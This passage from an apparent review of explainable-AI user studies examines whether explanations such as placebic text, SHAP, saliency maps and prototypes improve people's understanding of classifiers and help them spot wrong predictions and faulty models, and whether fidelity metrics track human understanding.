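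Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried this with a simulated nutrition app. Thirty people with an IT background, in three groups of ten, used the app to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations. Another saw empty ones. For example, the app asked for the mother's age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account". The third group saw real explanations of what the app calculated from these details and how certain it was.

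| Out of 10 people | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The groups were too small for significance tests. One of the explanations meant to be empty also promised that the recommended meal would give the best result. That promise may have persuaded people to choose the salad, whatever they felt about the app's reasoning.

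*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested what people had learned in a larger experiment. Its 189 online participants chose the best age for people to start claiming US Social Security pensions. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the correct answers. One group also saw useful explanations, such as that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. Another group saw empty explanations, such as that claiming at 70 produces the most benefits for this person. A third group saw no explanations.

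When people judged ten new cases without help, their estimates were off by an average of 2.52 years if they had previously seen useful explanations, 3.05 if they had seen empty ones and 2.87 if they had seen none. The difference between useful and empty explanations was significant, but those two groups' satisfaction with the AI agent was the same to within half a point on a seven-point scale.

Two of the three statements about satisfaction with the agent were about enjoyment, so it isn't surprising that the satisfaction ratings failed to detect learning. By contrast, people who thought the explanations had helped them understand the cases tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.32 between rating and error), as did people who felt the practice had prepared them well (−0.39). But participants had seen their test errors before they gave these ratings, so they may have been reporting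 how well they had done.

Empty explanations don't always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had people guess whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when they were given explanations that sounded plausible but didn't reflect its reasoning. The effect probably depends on how much people think they already know about the subject.

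### When the preferred explanation helps less

Buçinca and colleagues compared two kinds of informative explanation. Participants saw photographs of meals and judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. As an explanation, a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time showed either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer, which is a proxy task. In the other, 102 people made their own decisions about the meal. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with both kinds of explanation, 19 saw recommendations alone and 18 had no AI.

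| | Similar meals | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: preferred by | 62% | 38% |
| Predicting the AI: accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Own decision: preferred by | 37% | 63% |
| Own decision: accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Own decision: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

When people made their own decisions, most preferred the ingredient lists, and most found them more trustworthy (65%) and more helpful (68%). But people were significantly worse at rejecting wrong recommendations when they saw the lists. Ratings of perceived understanding did not differ between the two kinds of explanation. The preference reversed between the experiments, so ratings from a proxy task may not hold in real use.

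Buçinca and colleagues suspect that mental effort explains the reversal. People who had to predict the AI's answer couldn't avoid studying the explanations, and found ingredient lists more demanding. People making their own decisions could skip that work and follow the AI. In a smaller study, 11 people thought aloud while making their own decisions, and eight of them preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction task. Thinking aloud may have made them study the explanations more closely, so the method may not show how people normally read explanations.

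The preference for ingredient lists may not have been a mistake, though. If the AI is wrong a quarter of the time, the accuracies in the table average about 74% with similar meals and 73% with ingredient lists. If it were wrong less than about one time in six, accuracy would be slightly higher with ingredient lists. This assumes that the small difference when the AI was right is real, although it was not statistically significant. Which explanation is better therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong and how serious its errors are.

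Ratings and performance have also diverged for feature attributions, which are a different kind of explanation. In Hase and Bansal's study, students' ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them. In the introduction to *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, a review of 68 experiments on saliency maps, Müller (2024) notes that such maps often increased people's trust in an AI without improving the results of working with it.

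### Self-ratings before and after a test

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested whether people still believe they understand SHAP after being examined on it. Participants acted as private lenders. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a default risk predicted by a random forest, a model made of many decision trees. Red or blue shading showed how much each value in the table had raised or lowered the prediction from the average. Participants could load more requests or enter an imaginary one.

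Forty people took part under supervision by video call, and 107 educated crowd workers took part alone. They explored the table, wrote down how the model worked, took an eight-question test, and then saw the correct answers with their SHAP values. After each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. The researchers had explained that 1 meant being able to name the features, 4 meant knowing their relative importance, and 7 meant also knowing how individual values interact and affect the prediction.

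| Average self-rating after | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | not tested | 4.33 |
| Exploring the SHAP table | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing the test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The supervised group answered 2.85 questions correctly on average and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. By the end, 63% of the supervised group and 72% of the online group had lowered the rating they gave after exploring the table.

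Taking the test didn't reduce people's confidence in either group. Online participants' ratings fell significantly only when they saw their results. Supervised participants also lowered theirs after writing an explanation, perhaps because they put more effort into it: they spent about 11 minutes writing, and the online group about 7. (Self-ratings also fell in HIVE, a set of experiments on explanations of image classifiers.)

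The online group rated their understanding lower at the end than before they had seen any explanations. This doesn't mean that SHAP taught them nothing, because nobody took the test without having seen SHAP values. The test was also strict. In six questions, people had to choose which of five ranges contained the predicted risk, and someone who knew the relative importance of every feature could easily choose the wrong one. Some people may therefore have lowered a rating that was about right.

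### Why people feel that they understand

Chromik and colleagues attribute the fall to the illusion of explanatory depth, which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* summarises their procedure. People rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers, then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them. They then answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings dropped. They had overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than that of facts, stories or procedures.

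Chromik and colleagues list several likely causes, two of which fit feature attributions well. People who can name a system's parts tend to assume they know how the parts work together. A SHAP chart shows a number for each feature, but not how the features interact. One person in the loan study concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk and overlooked the effect of another feature. People also have no clear idea of what it would take to understand a complex system completely, so they can't tell how far they are from doing so, whereas they usually notice when they don't know a simple fact such as the name of a capital city.

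People may also answer an easier question than the one on the form. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* notes that "How does this work?" can be about using a device or about its mechanism, and that people may confuse the two. The first statement on the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, about understanding how the tool works, has the same ambiguity. A loan officer could sincerely agree with it because she knows which button displays the chart.

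*The Flatland Fallacy* describes a bias in which simple explanations make people believe they understand complex phenomena. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) reports an experiment in which more complex explanations lowered satisfaction. An explanation that leaves out important interactions could therefore get better ratings than one that includes them.

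The plausibility of an explanation also affects people's judgements. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, an image classification experiment, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made less sense to humans, even though they could observe how accurate it was. People could likewise underestimate a model that works well for strange reasons if an explanation showed those reasons faithfully.

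### When ratings are the right measure

Ratings are the right measure when the question is about people's feelings. A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors find heatmaps annoying should ask them. Their answers matter because even an informative explanation won't help if nobody wants to look at it.

*Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues, 2023) adapts a framework from research on recommender systems, in which users' perceptions help to explain how a system's properties affect their behaviour. Buçinca and colleagues likewise think trust and preference may predict whether people pay attention to explanations and follow the AI's advice. This is plausible, but none of the experiments above ran long enough to show whether people kept using a tool they had rated highly.

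Low ratings can also reveal confusion, and they are usually more informative than high ones because people tend to overestimate their understanding. They may not show what went wrong, but they show researchers where to start asking. Ratings also seem to be a better guide to whether an explanation is missing than to how good it is. In Buçinca and colleagues' second experiment, people rated the AI as more helpful with explanations (3.78 out of 5) than without (3.26), and their decisions were also more accurate with explanations (74% versus 68%).

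Ratings alone can't show that people understand a classifier better or will notice its mistakes. That requires a behavioural test, though ratings are a useful addition. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), participants rated their comprehension and also tried to pick the most accurate of three classifiers. Using both measures also identifies people who are confident but wrong, who are the most likely to act on a misreading.

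## Do explanations help people spot wrong predictions and faulty models?

People who confidently misread an explanation can do harm when they decide whether to act on a classifier's output. The main worry is overreliance, which means accepting a wrong output. An explanation could reduce overreliance by exposing a bad reason, or increase it by making a wrong output look well founded.

A developer deciding whether a whole model is fit for use needs to notice if the model relies on something it shouldn't, but doesn't need to catch every wrong prediction. Researchers have tested people both on spotting wrong predictions and on spotting faulty models.

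### Judging bird identifications

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, ran 19 studies with 950 Mechanical Turk workers, 50 in each study. Participants judged classifications of birds from 200 species or of everyday objects. The researchers hid the class names so that people had to rely on the explanations. They tested Grad-CAM and three classifiers that were designed to be interpretable:

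- BagNet collects evidence from small patches of the picture, draws a heatmap for each class and predicts the class with the highest total.
- ProtoPNet compares parts of the picture with prototypes, which are small patches of training pictures that stand for a class.
- ProtoTree also uses prototypes, but arranges them in a decision tree.

In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw four possible classes, each with its own explanation, and picked the correct one. For Grad-CAM and BagNet, they also picked the class they thought the model had predicted. The table shows the results for birds.

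| | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed a correct prediction | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Believed an incorrect prediction | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Picked the correct class when the model was right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Picked the correct class when the model was wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | – | – |
| Picked the model's answer when it was right | 69.2% | 50.4% | – | – |
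| Picked the model's answer when it was wrong | 53.6% | 30.0% | – | – |

With Grad-CAM, people believed wrong predictions almost as often as correct ones. A short calculation shows how little such judgements are worth. Suppose a model is right with probability $q$, and people accept a share $a$ of its correct predictions and reject a share $r$ of its wrong ones. Their judgements are then correct with probability

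$$qa + (1-q)r$$

Someone who accepts everything is correct with probability $q$. Judging each prediction therefore beats accepting everything only if

$$q < \frac{r}{r + (1-a)}$$

For Grad-CAM, this threshold is 0.328 / (0.328 + 0.276), or about 54%. If the model is right more often than that, people would make fewer mistakes by accepting every prediction than by judging as these participants did. The threshold is about 63% for BagNet and ProtoPNet, still well below the accuracy of most classifiers that anyone would deploy. (This counts both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If wrong predictions are much more costly, it may be worth rejecting some correct ones to catch them.)

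Kim and colleagues attribute these results to confirmation bias and conclude that explanations make people trust even wrong predictions. But the study had no group without explanations. The researchers argued that with the class names hidden, such a group would have had no relevant information. That is true, but the group would have shown how often people say "correct" by default. Without that rate, we can't tell how much of people's belief in the predictions came from the explanations.

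In the distinction task, guessing would be right 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM, people were right 71.2% of the time when the model was right, but only 26.4% when it was wrong. For everyday objects, the figures were 51.2% and 30.0%. The last two rows of the table show that people could often tell which class the network had predicted, even when it was wrong, perhaps because that class had the most convincing map. This may explain the gap, since anyone who chooses the most convincing map will do well when the network is right and badly when it is wrong. The 71.2% is therefore weak evidence that people can tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

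The prototype models had a different problem. ProtoTree calculates how similar each prototype is to part of the picture, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.06 with participants' ratings of the same similarities by eye. Participants seemed to understand decision trees in general, since they answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple one correctly, but they apparently didn't see the similarities that ProtoTree calculated.

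On average, participants rated their understanding of the method at 3.7 out of 5 before the task, 3.8 after it and 3.5 once they had seen their results. They still valued the explanations. Before switching to a model without them, they said they would require it to be 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses such as bird identification, 8.2% for medium-risk uses such as a grocery checkout and 10.9% for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars. So they would have given up the most accuracy for explanations in high-risk uses, although the explanations had done little to help them find mistakes. The question was hypothetical, and people might choose differently if the errors affected them.

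### Were the questions fair to prototype models?

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticised how HIVE tested ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. They object that people disagree about what each point on a fine-grained rating scale means, so the similarity ratings may be unreliable. They also note that some prototypes mark irrelevant background and make no sense. The rectangles that show where a prototype matches can mislead, because they may include parts of the bird when the model responded only to the background.

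Their most serious objection is that participants didn't see the models' real decision process. HIVE sorted the prototypes by class and hid the scores that the models use to reach a decision. It also simplified ProtoTree. The full tree has 511 decision nodes, and a decision can take up to ten steps, but participants worked through only the last two.

The simplification was deliberate, because people in pilot studies had found the full explanations overwhelming. Simplifying them limits what the results show about the original models, but the pilot studies also suggest that lay people would struggle to use the full explanations. The objections don't affect the Grad-CAM results.

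Davoodi and colleagues propose asking people simpler questions, such as which of two prototypes is better. This avoids rating scales, but a forced choice between explanations measures how plausible they seem. People could prefer a model's prototypes in every comparison even if those prototypes never help them spot a wrong prediction.

### Heatmaps compared with similar pictures

In ordinary use, people see the predicted class name and can compare it with the picture. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested this situation with 320 lay participants. About half judged ImageNet pictures and the others judged pictures of dog breeds. They saw each picture with the label that ResNet-34, an image network, had given it and the network's confidence, and decided whether the label was correct. One group saw nothing else. Each of the other groups also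 saw one of the following:

- a Grad-CAM map
- an extremal perturbation map, which marks a small part of the picture that keeps the class score as high as possible
- a control heatmap from a separate network, which marks the most eye-catching object and ignores the classifier
- the three training pictures from the predicted class that were most similar to the new picture, according to the network's own features.

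The network had classified a third of the pictures correctly and a third incorrectly. The rest were adversarial, meaning the researchers had altered them very slightly to make the network misclassify them. The table shows how often people judged the labels correctly.

| Shown with label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
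| Extremal perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Control heatmap | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three similar pictures | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On ImageNet, people did significantly better with similar pictures than with Grad-CAM or the control heatmap. Their results did not differ significantly between the three heatmaps, so the maps that reflected the classifier did not clearly help more than the control, which did not depend on it.

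Similar pictures can help people spot a wrong label. In one example, the network had labelled a bird called a bee-eater as a lorikeet. The three similar pictures showed lorikeets with a distinctive blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked, so people could see the mistake. A heatmap often just marks the main object, whether or not the label is correct.

People judging dog breed predictions did significantly worse with similar pictures or extremal perturbation maps than with the label and confidence alone. When the network confused two similar breeds, the similar pictures showed dogs that looked almost the same as the one in question, and lay people couldn't tell them apart.

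But Nguyen and colleagues also found that similar pictures gave the best results on dogs. When they left out the adversarial pictures and weighted the others by how often each kind occurs in the original dataset, people shown similar pictures reached 82.88% accuracy. Accepting the network's labels above a confidence threshold, without human judgment, gave 81.14%, and every other group scored lower than that.

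The two results probably fit together because most explanations made people accept more labels. This hurts accuracy in a test where two thirds of the labels are wrong, but helps in normal use, where most are right. On dogs, the same tendency can therefore look harmful or helpful depending on the share of wrong labels. A study that reports only overall accuracy on an artificial mix of right and wrong labels doesn't show whether an explanation would help in practice.

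With the same weighting on ImageNet, people who saw only labels and confidence reached 84.79%, compared with 80.79% for the network alone. The groups with heatmaps did better, and the best reached 88.77%. But people shown the control heatmap also beat the network alone by at least about six points, so some of the benefit of heatmaps may come simply from drawing people's attention to the object.

### Guessing a network's mistakes

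In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) told crowd workers that a network had misclassified a picture and asked them to guess which label it had given. Workers saw the correct label and chose from five options, which were the network's label and four drawn at random from the other ImageNet classes. Some workers also saw five saliency maps, one each from Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad and three from extremal perturbation at different settings.

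In the first experiment, workers guessed correctly 73% of the time with maps and 81% without. Most workers took part in both conditions, which used different pictures. The second experiment fixed both problems by using the same 200 pictures with separate groups of workers. The maps again lowered accuracy, from 73% to 63%.

The researchers had sorted the pictures by the likely cause of the mistake. The table shows the results of the second experiment, except for six pictures that seemed to be mislabeled in the dataset.

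| Likely cause of the mistake | Pictures | With maps | Without maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two classes look alike | 112 | 66% | 84% |
| The network looked at only part of the object | 44 | 57% | 52% |
| The network chose another object in the picture | 20 | 74% | 71% |
| The network relied on the setting | 18 | 41% | 59% |

Pictures of similar-looking classes account for almost all of the net loss, perhaps largely because of the test's design. The alternatives were random, so workers without maps could do well by choosing whatever looked most like the object, and five heatmaps could easily distract them from doing so. The maps might have done less harm if the alternatives had also looked like the object.

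The last row is more worrying, because saliency maps made people significantly worse at guessing the kind of mistake the maps are supposed to be good at exposing. For one picture of a bathroom, for example, the network predicted a shower curtain that wasn't there. With only 18 pictures, though, the result could depend heavily on a few of them.

### Choosing the better of two price models

People can also compare whole models, as in the first LIME experiment. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, had 796 Mechanical Turk workers choose between models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings. Models that predict prices aren't classifiers, but the bar charts that explained them work the same way.

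Each of the ten trials used two models, one trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. Both had to predict New York prices, so the Los Angeles model was less accurate. Participants saw an explanation of each model and picked the model they thought would be more accurate.

Some people saw SHAP values, others saw the weights of ridge or lasso regression (two simple linear models), and a control group saw random numbers drawn as the same kind of bar chart. The researchers also used two versions of the data, a dense one with 19 numeric features and a sparse one with eight more features, most of them for categories.

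| Share of correct choices | Dense data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

Dinu and colleagues suspect that participants shown random numbers did better than guessing because they chose the model with the smaller displayed error on the listing, although they had been told not to rely on this alone. That strategy would give the right answer in five of the ten dense trials and six of the ten sparse trials, which is very close to the control group's results.

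SHAP's 69.5% was about 9 points better than the control explanation, and on the dense data the improvement was only about 3 points. Without the control group, SHAP could only have been compared with guessing, which it beat by almost 20 points. Ridge regression did worst on the sparse data, well below the random numbers, although many researchers consider simple linear models interpretable by definition.

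### Deciding whether to sell a faulty classifier

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) broke classifiers in several ways and checked whether people noticed. Their 54 participants played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs with the predicted breeds and saliency maps, rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason. The table shows median ratings for three of the models.

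| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on a spurious signal | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A spurious signal is a feature that occurs with a class in the training data but has no real connection to it. In a separate check without participants, the researchers trained a network on pictures that showed every bird against the sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network could tell sky from bamboo 97% of the time with no animal in the picture, and the saliency maps highlighted the background.

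Most participants who rated the model with the spurious signal noticed that the maps didn't mark the part they expected. Some still recommended it, and Adebayo and colleagues concluded that people can't reliably identify faulty models from the maps. That conclusion seems slightly too harsh for two of the three methods, since the median rating was two points lower than for the sound model. But because everyone saw maps, it isn't clear how much of the difference was due to them.

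Participants firmly rejected the model trained with wrong labels. They also rejected a model whose top layer had random weights and one tested on breeds it had never learned. In all three cases they relied mainly on the predicted breeds, not the maps. This was sensible, because the maps hardly changed when the researchers corrected the wrong labels and so contained little evidence of that fault. A wrong breed name may also be easy to notice. People might pay more attention to the maps in a task where they can't judge the output themselves.

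### Faults that nobody has pointed out

A tester who knows about a possible fault can look for it, but developers often need to find faults they haven't thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, give the example of an engineer who receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital tag in the images.

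To study such cases, the researchers planted one of three signals in the training pictures of a single class: a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They then tested whether the network had come to rely on the signal. If $j$ is the class that had the signal in training, the spurious score is

$$P\big(f(x \text{ with signal}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

The score is how often the network switches to class $j$ when the researchers add the signal to a picture it had assigned to another class. They called a model spurious if the score was above 0.85, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class. They therefore knew which models were faulty without relying on any explanation.

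In a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, the researchers warned only some participants about possible spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV results or the most influential training pictures, except for a control group that saw only the model's predictions. Everyone rated whether they would recommend the model.

None of the explanations helped people who hadn't been warned. Among those who had, only TCAV helped, and only when the signal was visible. TCAV requires people to name the concept they want to test, so they must already suspect the tag.

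Part of the problem is that an explanation can reveal a fault only if it shows the reader evidence of that fault. Suppose the toy lender also deducts 10 points from anyone who applies through one branch, which handles 5% of applications. For an applicant from any other branch, a relevance chart gives this deduction a value of zero. A SHAP chart gives it −10 × (0 − 0.05) = +0.5, which is easy to overlook. An auditor who never sees an applicant from the penalised branch could read every relevance chart correctly and still miss the fault.

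Adebayo and colleagues compared explanations of normal models with explanations of models that relied on a spurious signal, using pictures without the signal. The more alike the explanations were, the less likely a reader was to notice the fault, and none of the methods conclusively exposed the faulty models. Saliency maps also caused false alarms because they could mark a signal that the model didn't use. The researchers recommend that anyone using a saliency map to confirm a suspected signal choose pictures that contain it and draw the map for the class associated with it.

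In a well-known 2019 success, however, Lapuschkin and colleagues used relevance propagation to discover that a classifier relied on a photographer's tag in its pictures. Experts can therefore use saliency maps to find a real fault in a classifier, as people did with the snow behind the wolves. Like the snow, a tag is easy to see and name, unlike a blurred background. Several of the researchers had also helped to invent relevance propagation, which gave them an advantage over most users.

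The discovery doesn't contradict the experiments. One success shows that people can find a fault, but not how often they would miss one. Only an experiment with planted faults can measure that, because the researchers know which faults there were to find.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to score explanations on their ability to reveal unknown spurious signals. It suggests that some explanations may be effective, which is a more favourable view than that of Adebayo and colleagues. Even if an explanation contains the necessary information, people still have to notice it.

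In more recent studies, people repair models as well as judge them. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describes six sessions in which computer science graduate students marked the concepts they considered spurious. Each session covered two datasets and two kinds of model that base their predictions on concepts or prototypes. The task resembles the LIME experiment in which workers struck out words. Like those workers, the students knew they were looking for something to remove, so the sessions don't test whether people would notice a fault unprompted.

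### When do saliency maps help?

Müller's review covered 68 experiments, 47 of which compared saliency maps with no explanation. The maps helped in 26 of these, had no clear effect in 33 and did harm in 14. These add up to more than 47 because one experiment can have several outcomes, such as a benefit for some pictures and none for others.

The task people were given made a large difference. Saliency maps helped more often in tasks about the AI, such as predicting its output or detecting a bias, than in tasks about the image, such as naming a bird species. The most consistent evidence of a benefit came from tasks where people looked for bugs and biases. Müller counts both bug studies by Adebayo and colleagues as evidence of a benefit because people who saw maps gave faulty models lower ratings, but the researchers stressed that people didn't reject those models outright. The disagreement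 is partly about what counts as a benefit. A small shift in ratings is useful if several people check a model, but not if one person has to decide whether it is safe.

The effect of maps also depended on whether the AI was right. In tasks about the AI, maps usually helped only when its prediction was wrong, while in tasks about the image they helped only when it was right. This makes sense because someone checking the AI needs to notice that it relied on the wrong part of the image, while someone classifying an image needs to find the useful features. A map for a wrong prediction may point them to the wrong ones.

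The evidence for this pattern is limited. For tasks about the AI, Müller cites five publications that support it and four exceptions, including Shen and Huang. In several of the exceptions, the maps looked almost the same for right and wrong predictions. For tasks about the image, much of the evidence comes from studies in which people learned how an accurate network tells similar classes apart. The review also counts outcomes without weighting them by the size or quality of the study. The studies it covers most often used ResNet, VGG and Inception, so it provides little evidence about newer networks.

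In several of the reviewed studies, people relied too much on the AI. They tended to infer that it was right when a map highlighted informative areas, and they sometimes copied its mistakes. In one study, maps made people agree more with predictions the AI was unsure about and less with those it was confident about. Similarly, professional developers looking for bugs sometimes stopped once they had found one apparent problem in a few examples.

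### Do explanations have to let people check the answer?

A 2023 review by Fok and Weld, which Müller discusses, suggests that explanations help only to the extent that people can use them to verify the AI's answer, which would explain why they so often fail. A SHAP chart, for example, shows how the lender reached its score, but not whether the applicant will repay. A loan officer could check the missed payment against her records and catch a data error, but she couldn't use the chart to check whether the formula is any good.

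The results with similar pictures fit this account well. People could compare a bee-eater with three lorikeets and see that the label was wrong, but they couldn't do this with two nearly identical dog breeds, and the pictures didn't help them catch the network's mistakes there. What people can verify therefore depends on what they know as well as on the explanation. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues proved that an explanation derived only from the model can't reveal errors to someone who has no intuitions about the task.

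Being able to check an answer, however, helps only if people make the effort to do it. In Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment, participants could partly check the ingredient lists against the photographs, but when the AI was wrong, the lists helped them less than similar meals did.

The word "only" is also too strong. In some of the studies that Müller reviewed, people who saw saliency maps while learning to tell similar classes apart later classified new pictures more accurately, because they had learned from the maps where to look. Explanations can also help people predict a model's output, as Grad-CAM did for huskies and wolves, or choose between two models, as SHAP did on the sparse Airbnb data. Neither task required people to verify whether a particular answer was correct.

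The argument is therefore most convincing for decisions about whether to accept a single prediction. Even there, the evidence is indirect, because heatmaps and similar pictures differ in many ways besides how easily people can use them to check an answer. None of the experiments above tested the argument directly by giving two groups the same explanation but only one group the means to check it, such as a field guide to the birds.

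## Does higher fidelity lead to better understanding?

People in these experiments may have missed wrong predictions and faulty models partly because the explanations were inaccurate. If a heatmap marks a part of the picture that the classifier didn't rely on, even a careful reader will get a false idea of the classifier. So it seems natural to measure fidelity and try to raise it.

Baer and colleagues point out that this reasoning assumes both that the explanation reflects what drives the classifier and that people understand the classifier better as a result. Functional metrics such as deletion, insertion and localisation scores address only the first assumption. Anyone who takes a higher score to mean that users will understand the classifier better is relying on the second.

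Most researchers who tested the second link checked whether existing explanation methods with better scores also helped people more. Baer and colleagues instead controlled the fidelity of the heatmaps.

### Do methods with better scores help people more?

Colin and colleagues measured how much each of six attribution methods improved people's predictions of a network's output, which they call Utility, and compared this with the methods' deletion scores, a measure of fidelity. They found no positive link and describe the relationship as weak and possibly negative. The methods that helped least with huskies and leaves had some of the best deletion scores, and fidelity didn't explain why every method failed on the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that focusing too heavily on fidelity may make explanations less useful.

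The data do not fully support that suggestion. With six methods per dataset, a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 to be statistically significant. Deletion scores are also an imperfect measure of fidelity. Colin and colleagues mention the criticism that these scores favour methods that internally use the same filler as the test. Picard and colleagues proved that gradient × input, which came last on the leaves and tied for last on the huskies, is optimal for linear models when the filler is zeros. A good deletion score for such a method may partly reflect the choice of filler.

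In HIVE, Kim and colleagues tested three localisation scores, which measure how well a heatmap covers the labelled object, on Grad-CAM maps. The scores had almost no correlation with how confident people were in the network's prediction. They also had no meaningful relationship with people's choices when they had to pick the correct class out of four.

This is weak evidence about fidelity. A faithful map of a wrong prediction should make people less confident, so confidence is a poor measure of understanding. Localisation is also a poor measure of fidelity, because the network may use different features than people would, as *AttributionLab* (2023) notes.

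Nguyen and colleagues found that automatic scores correlated poorly with how accurately people judged a network's labels using its heatmaps. Baer and colleagues report that participants often succeeded even when the heatmap located the object badly, which suggests that they recognised the object themselves. A better heatmap can't help much in such a task, so the correlation could be weak even if fidelity matters a great deal in other tasks.

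### When ratings, behaviour and metrics disagree

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared ratings, behavioural tests and functional metrics for the same three methods. They analysed answers from 166 people, nearly all graduates in information or communication technology. Each person saw maps from Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME for ResNet50, the image classifier that Colin and colleagues used in their test with foxes.

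In each of 12 rounds, participants studied three pictures from one class and their maps. They estimated what percentage of that class the network classified correctly, then predicted which of six more pictures it would get right. At the end, they rated their trust and filled in the eight-item Explanation Satisfaction Scale. The table shows some of the results.

| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
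|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (out of 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy (points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about further pictures | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Localisation (higher is better) | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the groups. People estimated the network's accuracy significantly better with Grad-CAM than with LIME or guided backpropagation, and made significantly fewer wrong predictions with Grad-CAM than with LIME. But guided backpropagation scored best on four of the seven functional metrics, compared with two for Grad-CAM and one for LIME.

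The behavioural differences were small. Grad-CAM improved accuracy estimates by two or three points, and people in all three groups were wrong about well over a third of the further pictures. Since nobody judged the network without maps, the study can't show whether any of the methods helped.

Guided backpropagation did surprisingly well on the metrics, given that its maps barely changed when researchers scrambled a network's weights. Yona and Greenfeld showed that the result of this check depends on the images used, so the method may be more faithful than it seemed. Alternatively, its high scores may reflect something other than fidelity, such as crisp outlines. If so, the metrics did not measure fidelity well, and we can learn little about whether fidelity helps people from the disagreement between people and metrics. Kares and colleagues suggest that guided backpropagation may suit audits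 where faithfulness matters most, though they call the evidence inconclusive. Given the scrambled-weights result, I would want much stronger evidence before using it there.

Kares and colleagues also checked whether, within each method, people made better estimates for the classes whose maps scored better. Of 21 such tests, 12 were significant, but in seven of those, better scores went with worse estimates. With LIME, for example, better deletion scores went with better estimates, while better insertion scores went with worse ones. Kares and colleagues conclude that these metrics can't replace user studies.

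Even the significant results are unreliable, because the study had only 12 classes and the analysis allowed for differences between people but not between classes. If a few classes were easy to judge for an unrelated reason and their maps happened to score well, the analysis would show a spurious link between the metric and understanding.

Kares and colleagues may also have read one metric backwards. They took low values of both entropy and sparseness as signs of a concise map, but the two metrics rank the three methods in opposite orders. A sparse map should be concise, so sparseness is more likely the one they misread. Reversing their interpretation of sparseness would make two of the seven surprising results expected.

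### Why comparing methods can't isolate fidelity

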